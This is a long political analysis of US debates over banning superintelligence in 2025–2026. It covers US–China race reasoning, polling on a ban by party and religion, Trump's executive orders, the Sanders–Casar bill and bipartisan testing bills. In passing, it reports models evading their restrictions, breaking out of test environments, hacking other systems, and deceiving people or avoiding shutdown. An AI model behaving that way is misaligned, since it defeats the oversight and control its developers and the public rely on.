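Miller is therefore right that stopping together can be stable, but he is wrong that it would be easy, because both governments have to believe the danger is high. Suppose America puts the danger at 20% and China puts it at 5%. China then expects to gain 5 by racing alone, so it will race even if America stops. America knows this, so it does better to race too.

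The American government may have been less frightened than the Chinese government in 2026. A president who calls the danger a hoax is in effect putting *p* close to zero, which makes racing the better choice whatever China does. It is harder to tell what Chinese leaders believe. China's executive vice foreign minister, who spoke just before Kratsios at the Security Council in September 2025, said that AI must remain under human control and that the United Nations should play a central role in governing it. A government could say this sincerely or to embarrass Washington, and the minister gave no estimate of the risk.

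Miller's claim that nobody would be tempted to cheat depends on his belief that even a superintelligence American developers could control would ruin everything Americans value. If so, the winner ends up about as badly off as the loser instead of getting 10, and racing gains nothing even against a rival who races. The argument then works, but only if both governments share that belief. Miller said only that "maybe" Xi could be persuaded that a Chinese superintelligence would take power from the Communist Party. Trump and the accelerationists believe the opposite about an American one.

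Each country must also be able to check that the other has stopped. With the numbers in the table, America should stop only if it thinks China is more than about 55% likely to stop. That threshold rises to about 87% if America puts the danger at 12%, and falls to 16% if it puts the danger at 50%. Verification therefore matters most to governments that are moderately worried, which are probably the ones negotiators would face.

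Checking would be difficult because a large data centre, though easy to see from above, looks the same from outside whether its chips are running a shopping website or training a superintelligence. Inspectors would need access to the buildings, records of how the chips are used, and an agreed limit to check them against. Kratsios has rejected the kind of international body that might do this. He repeated at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Two governments could still agree to inspect each other without such a body, as America and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles.

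Bannon's plan to "quarantine" American AI from China, as Curi quotes him, is meant to avoid the need for trust. If China could not race, America could stop without fear of coming second. But the quarantine would have to be nearly complete, and existing American export controls are far from that. In July 2025 Goldman summarised a *Financial Times* investigation that found more than $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months despite the controls. A quarantine also would not address the danger from American superintelligence unless domestic rules followed, and Beijing might see it as preparation to win the race.

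Sanders's proposal fits the example best, because it would commit both countries to stop at the same time. He called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. But this would require some form of inspection and the cooperation of a president who does not want to stop. Sanders's policy also partly conflicts with Bannon's, because a negotiator might offer access to American chips in return for inspections, which Bannon would rule out from the start.

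Trump and Xi did reach some agreements that autumn. After their Washington summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading because the two governments had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI in general. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These agreements could reduce the risk of an accidental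 war, and regular talks might in time give each government a better idea of how dangerous the other thinks AI is, but the agreements do not stop either country from building superintelligence.

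## What do Republican and religious Americans think of a ban?

Most Americans tell pollsters that nobody should build superintelligence, at least until it is safe. Republicans probably agree, since they are almost as worried about AI as Democrats and almost as willing to regulate it. But the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the most detailed polls on a ban, did not publish the answers by party or religion. The surveys also can't show that Bannon, Beck or the clergy changed many minds, and a majority already favoured a ban in 2023.

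### The October 2025 poll

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll that the institute released with the Statement, surveying 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", rated reasons for and against developing it, and chose how developers should proceed (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

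Thirty percent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superintelligence. Transformer reported that another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The institute publicised the combined figure of 64%. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought in", meaning they would let developers build it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as "ambiguous".

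Only the 34% chose something close to the Statement's conditional prohibition. The 30% wanted a permanent one, so they can be counted as opponents of building superintelligence now, but not as people who would accept it once scientists agreed it was safe. Neither answer included the Statement's second condition, public buy-in.

The firm did not break down the 64% by party, but it reported that 47% of the bought-in group were Republicans. If Republicans made up about 40% of the sample, roughly 19% of them were bought in, compared with 16% of all adults, so they would be only slightly keener on superintelligence than adults overall. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach to advanced AI among both Republicans and Democrats.

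Respondents read arguments for and against building superhuman AI. About two-thirds thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and about as many thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. But they also read that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps "months or even weeks". Other experts doubt this, and reading it may have made some respondents more cautious.

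Among people who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the test favored people who follow AI safety advocates, because it included questions about AI's ability to deceive people and to avoid being shut down. People who described themselves as advanced or expert users of the technology were more likely to be in favor of it.

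### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race?

Hardin quotes Max Tegmark as saying at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted developers to build the technology "as quickly as possible". Tegmark's figure seems to come from subtracting that 5% from 100%.

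The other 95% did not all oppose a race. They include the ambiguous 16%, people who were not sure, and about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes, which is how companies came to be racing. Excluding the whole bought-in group lowers the figure to 84%, and only 64% asked for development to stop.

Other answers in the survey also suggest that 5% is too low an estimate of support for unrestricted development. When Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches to advanced AI separately, 39% of the people with the lowest test scores supported "unrestricted development". That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to about 6% of adults. Some of them may also have supported regulation, because respondents could endorse more than one approach. Tegmark could have accurately said that very few Americans wanted maximum speed and that almost two-thirds wanted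 a halt, at least until the technology was safe.

### Later polls on a ban

In February 2026 the institute asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed with banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed. The Pro-Human AI Declaration proposed the same ban in March.

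The resulting 69% is probably a little high. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and these respondents had just compared six pairs of opposing visions of AI. In the last pair, 80% preferred the vision that kept humans in charge. The question about a ban then appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge" and did not define superintelligence. Even so, respondents were less sure of the ban than of the four other principles listed with it, which covered matters such as off-switches and human authority over AI. At least 62% strongly agreed with each of those four.

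The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters preferred the vision with humans in charge. It calls the results bipartisan but does not break down support for the ban by how people voted.

Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought people would keep little or no control over such AI. The firm's question differed from the one that found 69% support for a ban, so the lower figure does not show that support fell. It also asked only about companies, so the 58% could include people who want the government to build superintelligence.

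In another poll that September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 68% of voters backed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). A week later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These results seem to conflict, but both can be true, since people may want to stop superintelligence and only slow other AI development. However, the bill would also pause advanced AI, and poll respondents could not learn everything it would forbid from its name alone.

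The closest figure for Republican support comes from an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). One group of 1,477 people rated the Republican Party 5.4 out of 7 on average and the Democratic Party 2.45, so they were evidently Republicans. About 41% agreed that the development, training and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". That would be far stricter than a ban on superintelligence, because it covers systems people already use. Support of 41% is high for such a severe measure, although some respondents had read about candidates using AI deceptively.

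### Concern and regulation by party

Many polls cited in support of a ban measure only how many people worry about AI or support regulating it. People who worry about AI don't necessarily want it regulated, and even those who want strict regulation may not want a ban.

Worry about AI is widespread in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February 2026, while only 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44% in April 2025. Respondents could give any of these answers without supporting a law.

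Support for regulation is also broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. The most careful evidence comes from the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in which people also considered the case against regulation. Respondents took seriously the argument that rules could harm innovation, but still favoured all five proposals. Majorities in both parties also favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, so most Republicans support banning at least one form of AI.

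The party gaps are usually small. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Rutgers asked about strict regulation in August 2026, in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly in a poll that ended on 1 June, and again in July. Pew's comparison comes from a June 2025 survey, which *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces.

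| What people were asked | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 66% | 71% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | 56% | 68% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 79% | 88% |
| Regulate AI strictly | Rutgers, August 2026 | 57% | 62% |
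| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 80% of voters preferred careful AI development and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development. This matters because opponents of a ban would bring up China in a campaign.

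A poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a conservative free-market think tank, found much more enthusiasm for powerful AI. Beliefnet reported that 41% of the 1,496 likely voters under 40 surveyed would give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, as would 55% of the conservatives among them. It is hard to believe that so many young conservatives have thought this through and want it, but the result is a good reason not to assume that conservative voters instinctively share Bannon's hostility to AI.

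Sponsorship is a reason for caution about the other polls too. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban, Data for Progress supports progressive causes, and the Institute for Family Studies opposed preemption and took a grant from the Future of Life Institute. These interests affect which questions the groups asked and which answers they put in the headline, though nothing here shows that they altered their results. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC have less at stake, but their questions here were about AI in general.

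### Religious Americans

Neither of the Future of Life Institute's polls reports views by religion, so they can't show whether evangelicals or Catholics favour a ban more than other people do. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does, but it measured concern rather than support for a ban. In spring 2025, 72% of its 1,067 likely voters expressed concern. Results for Trump voters are a poor substitute for results by religion, because they include secular Republicans and leave out religious Democrats.

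The evidence on religious messages is better. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026), with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. The survey showed voters quotations without naming the speakers. Pope Leo's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment" had the support of 60%, and 44% agreed with Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and almost as many disagreed.

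The pope's sentence therefore appealed to people who did not know it was his. Because nobody saw the names, the test can't show whether his authority would persuade Catholics, or whether Hawley's name would attract Republicans and repel Democrats. The pope's sentence was also about developers' conscience, so even someone eager to build superintelligence could agree with it.

### Do party cues change opinions?

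In a randomised experiment, Toscano and Stone also told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral about preemption, but those in the states with larger samples were more hostile, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* concluded that supporting preemption would cost Republicans votes in such states. The researchers assigned the positions at random, so they can fairly compare their effects,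 but they recommended caution about how many people would really change their vote. None of the candidates proposed banning superintelligence.

A later poll hints that voters' support for AI safety testing depends partly on which party they associate with it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported a White House proposal to vet AI models for safety when asked on 7 May 2026. The two groups were equally supportive when the institute asked about safety testing for national security and for families without mentioning the White House. The White House label apparently lowered support among Harris voters or raised it among Trump voters, but the questions also differed in other ways, and the institute did not assign the label at random.

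Other research is only suggestive. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to want developers to control AI's output for safety and bias. Voters may be following their parties, or they may choose parties that already share their views. The election-campaign study varied party labels experimentally, but the labels showed which party had used AI deceptively, not who wanted to restrict it.

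Pollsters could directly test whether Bannon's and Trump's positions affect Republican support for a ban on superintelligence. They could tell a random third of Republican respondents that Bannon supports the ban, another third that Trump opposes calls to slow AI, and the rest nothing. They could also test whether religious leaders affect evangelicals' support by comparing answers with and without Moore's or Kim's endorsement.

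### Did Republicans follow Bannon?

Most Americans supported a ban before the 2025 Statement existed. In the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 62.9% of respondents wanted to ban artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. That is close to the 64% in 2025, though the questions differed. In the 2023 survey, 71.1% also wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, so Bannon, who had been broadcasting his dislike of transhumanism since 2021, had a large potential audience. But a conservative podcast is unlikely to explain a national majority that must have included many Democrats.

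Republicans were worried about AI before their best-known commentators called for a ban. In Pew's surveys from 2021 on, they were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, but that difference had disappeared by June 2025.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) is the most detailed record of the change. Jones, a sociologist, has asked 11 people a day since April 2024 how far they agree that they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, ending on 31 May 2026. He estimates that it started falling around 18 April 2025, before Bannon's attacks that June and six months before the Statement. The daily samples are small and not perfectly representative, so the date is approximate.

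Since December 2024, the month after Trump's election victory, Republicans in the same series have supported AI development more than Democrats have. Rutgers found a similar reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party is in government. This fits the timing better than Bannon's influence does, since Republicans were becoming friendlier to AI relative to Democrats as his campaign grew louder.

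Bannon may still have kept some Republicans from moving further, but none of the pollsters cited here asked Republicans the same question about a ban before and after he signed, so it's impossible to tell. Even a comparison of two polls would be weak evidence. In YouGov's polls, the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too quickly fell by ten points in under two months, but each poll included only a few hundred Republicans, so some of that drop could be chance.

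### Support without urgency

The Seismic Foundation found that the risk to humanity's existence ranks last among public worries about AI. This is compatible with 64% or 69% support for a ban, because survey respondents can agree with a proposal without giving up another policy for it or voting against a candidate they otherwise like.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and economic growth. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so their answers do not show which they would put first.

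Parents' answers to Toscano and Stone are more informative because they compare AI with worries outside technology. AI's effect on their children's job prospects worried 38% of them, fewer than health (51%), crime (50%) or the quality of education (47%), but well above passing on religious practice (26%). The fear these parents shared was about work, and a ban on superintelligence would address it only in part.

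Voters also do not yet associate AI with either party. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 20% thought Republicans handled AI better, 19% chose Democrats and 33% thought neither party handled it well. Bill McInturff, one of the pollsters, called AI "up for grabs". Both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue in the poll.

Resignation to superhuman AI may further weaken the demand for a ban. Two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents in 2025 expected someone to develop it, and about half expected it within five years. Many of them must have opposed a technology they thought was coming anyway. Tegmark had tried to change that expectation in his interview with Beck.

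## Has restraint on AI become a partisan cause?

Restraint on AI had not become a partisan cause by December 2026, but the parties' leaders increasingly disagreed about it. Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored several bills to test or control advanced AI, and some of Donald Trump's best-known allies asked him to require government approval for new models. But the only bill to ban superintelligence came from the left, and Trump had begun to blame Democrats for public worry about AI.

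### How an issue acquires a party

Most people have few firm opinions about most policies. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller explained how people form opinions. They hear arguments from politicians, journalists and experts, often with an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader or commentator that shows followers which side an argument comes from. They tend to accept arguments from their own side and reject those they recognise as the other side's. When a pollster calls, they base their answers on the accepted arguments they happen to remember.

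Zaller's account predicts that when leaders of both parties agree, the public moves in the same direction, and people who follow politics closely move furthest. When leaders divide by party, it predicts that attentive Republicans and Democrats move apart, while people who pay little attention hardly change. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals supported the war while leaders of both parties did, and turned against it when liberal leaders did.

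Edward Carmines and James Stimson studied how such a division becomes lasting in *Issue Evolution* (1989), using race as their main case. In the 1950s neither party clearly stood for civil rights. The 1958 elections brought a group of liberal northern Democrats into the Senate, and the Republicans' 1964 presidential nominee, Barry Goldwater, had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Party activists sorted themselves first, and ordinary voters followed over many years. Voters had to notice that the parties differed and care about the difference, and most new issues never reach that point.

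Cross-party support for a bill can be a poor guide to how voters will come to see the parties on that issue. Twenty-seven of the 33 Republican senators voted for the Civil Rights Act in 1964, yet voters came to associate the party with Barry Goldwater, its presidential nominee that year, who had opposed it. If AI follows the same course, Trump's position and those of the 2028 nominees will matter more than who sponsors any one bill.

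Partisan coding is the process by which voters and politicians come to see a position as belonging to one party. If this were happening to restraint on AI, party leaders would take opposing positions, bills would have sponsors from only one party, and roll-call votes would split along party lines. The industry's political money would go mainly to one party, and voters would eventually divide by party too.

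### Trump, his allies and his orders

In May 2026, Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer, Brendan Steinhauser and dozens of other Trump allies wrote to the president about the most powerful AI models, in a letter organised by Humans First. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon told Axios. The signatories compared AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, which need official approval, and wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They asked for less than the ban Bannon had endorsed in October 2025, but for more than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because officials could refuse to approve a model.

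Trump was then about to sign an order that offered them much less. It would have let companies voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. On 21 May, hours before the ceremony, he called off the signing. He said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

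*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Trump backed off the order after phone calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the plan. Trump's advisers disagreed in public. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

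On 2 June Trump signed an order after all. It authorised the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model" and to set up a way for developers to submit them for review before release, though submission was still voluntary (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Klare attributes the change to evidence of models evading their restrictions, and to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding software flaws. He does not mention the letter from Trump's allies, so it's hard to credit them with the order.

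In a memorandum of 6 June on the government's own use of AI, Trump banned its use for unlawful surveillance of Americans and let agencies end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with administration policy. This followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Klare treats both documents as signs of caution, but agencies could also use the power to end contracts to punish a company for being cautious.

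Trump's language became much more partisan in September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic caused public alarm. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for rising concern about data centres and AI risk. He also promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. In Zaller's terms, these remarks were a direct cue to Republicans that worry about AI belonged to the other party. At the United Nations a few days later, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

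His policy was less relaxed than his language. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that committed the companies to internal controls and independent auditors. He also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Democratic bill requiring approval before any advanced model is released would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

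So Republicans were getting mixed signals from Trump. Voters are more likely to hear that the danger is a hoax than to hear about a deadline for hiring auditors, so his words may shape his party's views more than his policy does. But a Republican who wants regulation can defend it as building on Trump's policy.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including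 by overthrowing the US government.

The first definition sets a much lower bar than the 2025 Statement does, because a system could meet it by matching people at many tasks, which is closer to AGI. The second fits the fear of losing control better, because it depends on what a system could do to people rather than how many kinds of work it can do.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor the most advanced systems, remove dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A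 company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. The United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The sponsors defended the pause partly by citing the industry's own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or delay work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. This is a strong argument for a pause because the companies chose that standard themselves. It is weaker support for a permanent ban, since each company promised to stop only until it had better safeguards.

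Casar also complained that the technology was "less regulated than the average food truck". Bannon had made nearly the same complaint a year earlier, comparing AI with nail salons. But no Republican sponsored the bill, and the supporters named in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) were AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. According to the same report, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

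Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that both men, speaking at the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, thought Washington was moving too slowly on AI, though Bannon preferred an executive order to a law. On the same day, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own testing bill. There is no sign that Hawley or Glenn Beck took a public position on the Sanders–Casar bill.

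Steinhauser told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, put the harshest part of the bill, the corporate death penalty, in the headline of Stoll's article, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.

It is not clear whether conservatives held back because of the bill's contents or its sponsors. The bill included a new federal department, a pause on other advanced AI and a permanent ban, none of which were in the conditional prohibition that Bannon and Beck signed. A conservative could sincerely object to all three. Casar's later idea of a "skinny bill" against AI systems that improve themselves would be a fairer test, since most of those objections would not apply. If right-wing populists rejected that too, dislike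 of its sponsors would be the more likely explanation.

### Who sponsors the milder bills

Republicans were much more willing to publicly support testing, audits and emergency controls. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists several joint efforts that gained attention in September. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted companies to build in a "kill switch" that would let a person shut a system down. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder Stop Rogue AI Act, Common Dreams reported.

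| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, September 2025 | One Republican, one Democrat | Compulsory government testing, with no power to block a model |
| Lieu–Moran | One Democrat, one Republican | A switch that lets a person shut a system down |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Six members from both parties | Transparency, incident reports and outside audits, with limits on state laws |
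| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | One independent, one Democrat | A permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Two Democrats, one Republican | Government testing, power to block a model, and limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | One Democrat | Government approval before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | A Democrat, with no Republican formally on it | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

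The bills in the table suggest that Republican sponsors become rarer as the restrictions get tighter. Of the three bills in December that would let officials block a dangerous model, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. But the FRONTIER Act suggests that strictness may not be the only reason. The July version overrode state laws, while the revised version, which no longer has Obernolte's name on it, does not override stronger ones. He may have objected to that change more than to any safety rule. Trahan has said that the two of them are still talking.

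The SAFE AI Act comes closer to the 2025 Statement than any other bill with Republican backing. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal use as well as before release, which closes a gap in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A testing centre in the Commerce Department could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research, a likely route to superintelligence. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

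Maloy described the bill in much more modest terms. She said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". She praised the bill's clear rules, its outside checks and the room it left for Utah and other states, and she did not mention superintelligence. Jacobs, by contrast, spoke of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Maloy's modest description may be the easiest way to get Republican votes for strict measures, but a member who joined for the clear rules might leave if the testing centre used its powers to stop a company's research.

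### The votes that did not happen

Roll-call votes would be better evidence of partisanship than sponsorship, because every member has to choose a side. Congress held almost none on AI safety in 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson then let the House leave for six weeks without acting and warned Congress to "not smother American innovation". The Senate's near-unanimous vote in July 2025 was about state powers, so it's a poor guide to how senators would vote on a federal safety law.

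Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. One senator's objection is usually enough to stop a bill from being fast-tracked, so this shows that some Republicans opposed the bills, or opposed rushing them, but not how most would have voted.

Congressional leaders who keep AI bills from reaching a vote also make restraint on AI slower to become a partisan issue. Voters can't see how the parties differ if Congress never votes, and Republicans who privately favour testing don't have to choose between Trump and public opinion. This could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and can decide which bills get a vote.

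Some Republicans have supported restraints on AI. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Florida, under Ron DeSantis, went much further and sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That restriction would apply to only one company and isn't specific to superintelligence, but like the Statement, it would stop development until a condition was met.

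### Money and candidates in the midterms

AI companies and their investors gave to both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the November elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that hide their donors.

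The largest network opposed to regulation, Leading the Future, had a separate arm for each party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, ran an advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026) examined both, among more than 300 online video campaigns, in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Neither slogan was about AI. This spending is good evidence that the industry thought it could still win over both parties, because donors who expected one party to protect them would not need to praise candidates for opposite reasons.

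Groups that wanted more regulation spent more on the races themselves. Gage counts $44.4 million spent by AI safety and populist super PACs up to 6 November, against $27.9 million by the tech right. These figures are much lower than the Campaign Legal Center's because they cover reported spending on races, not donations. The industry's opponents also had public opinion on their side. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

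Two populist AI groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Across ten states, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But campaign groups can pick opponents who are likely to lose anyway, and people can vote against a data centre without opposing superintelligence. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question put the two together, so some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

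Politicians were slow to use the issue. In September, Winsor (2026) wrote in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that neither party had claimed the backlash against technology companies and that Democratic leaders seemed reluctant to. Wilkins (2026) made much the same complaint nine days later in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI*. But by the end of October, Mills and Curi (2026) found in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats were making anxiety about AI a rallying cry. Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible candidates, had announced AI plans within days of each other. Progressives wanted Democratic presidential candidates to make a ban on superintelligence a priority, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

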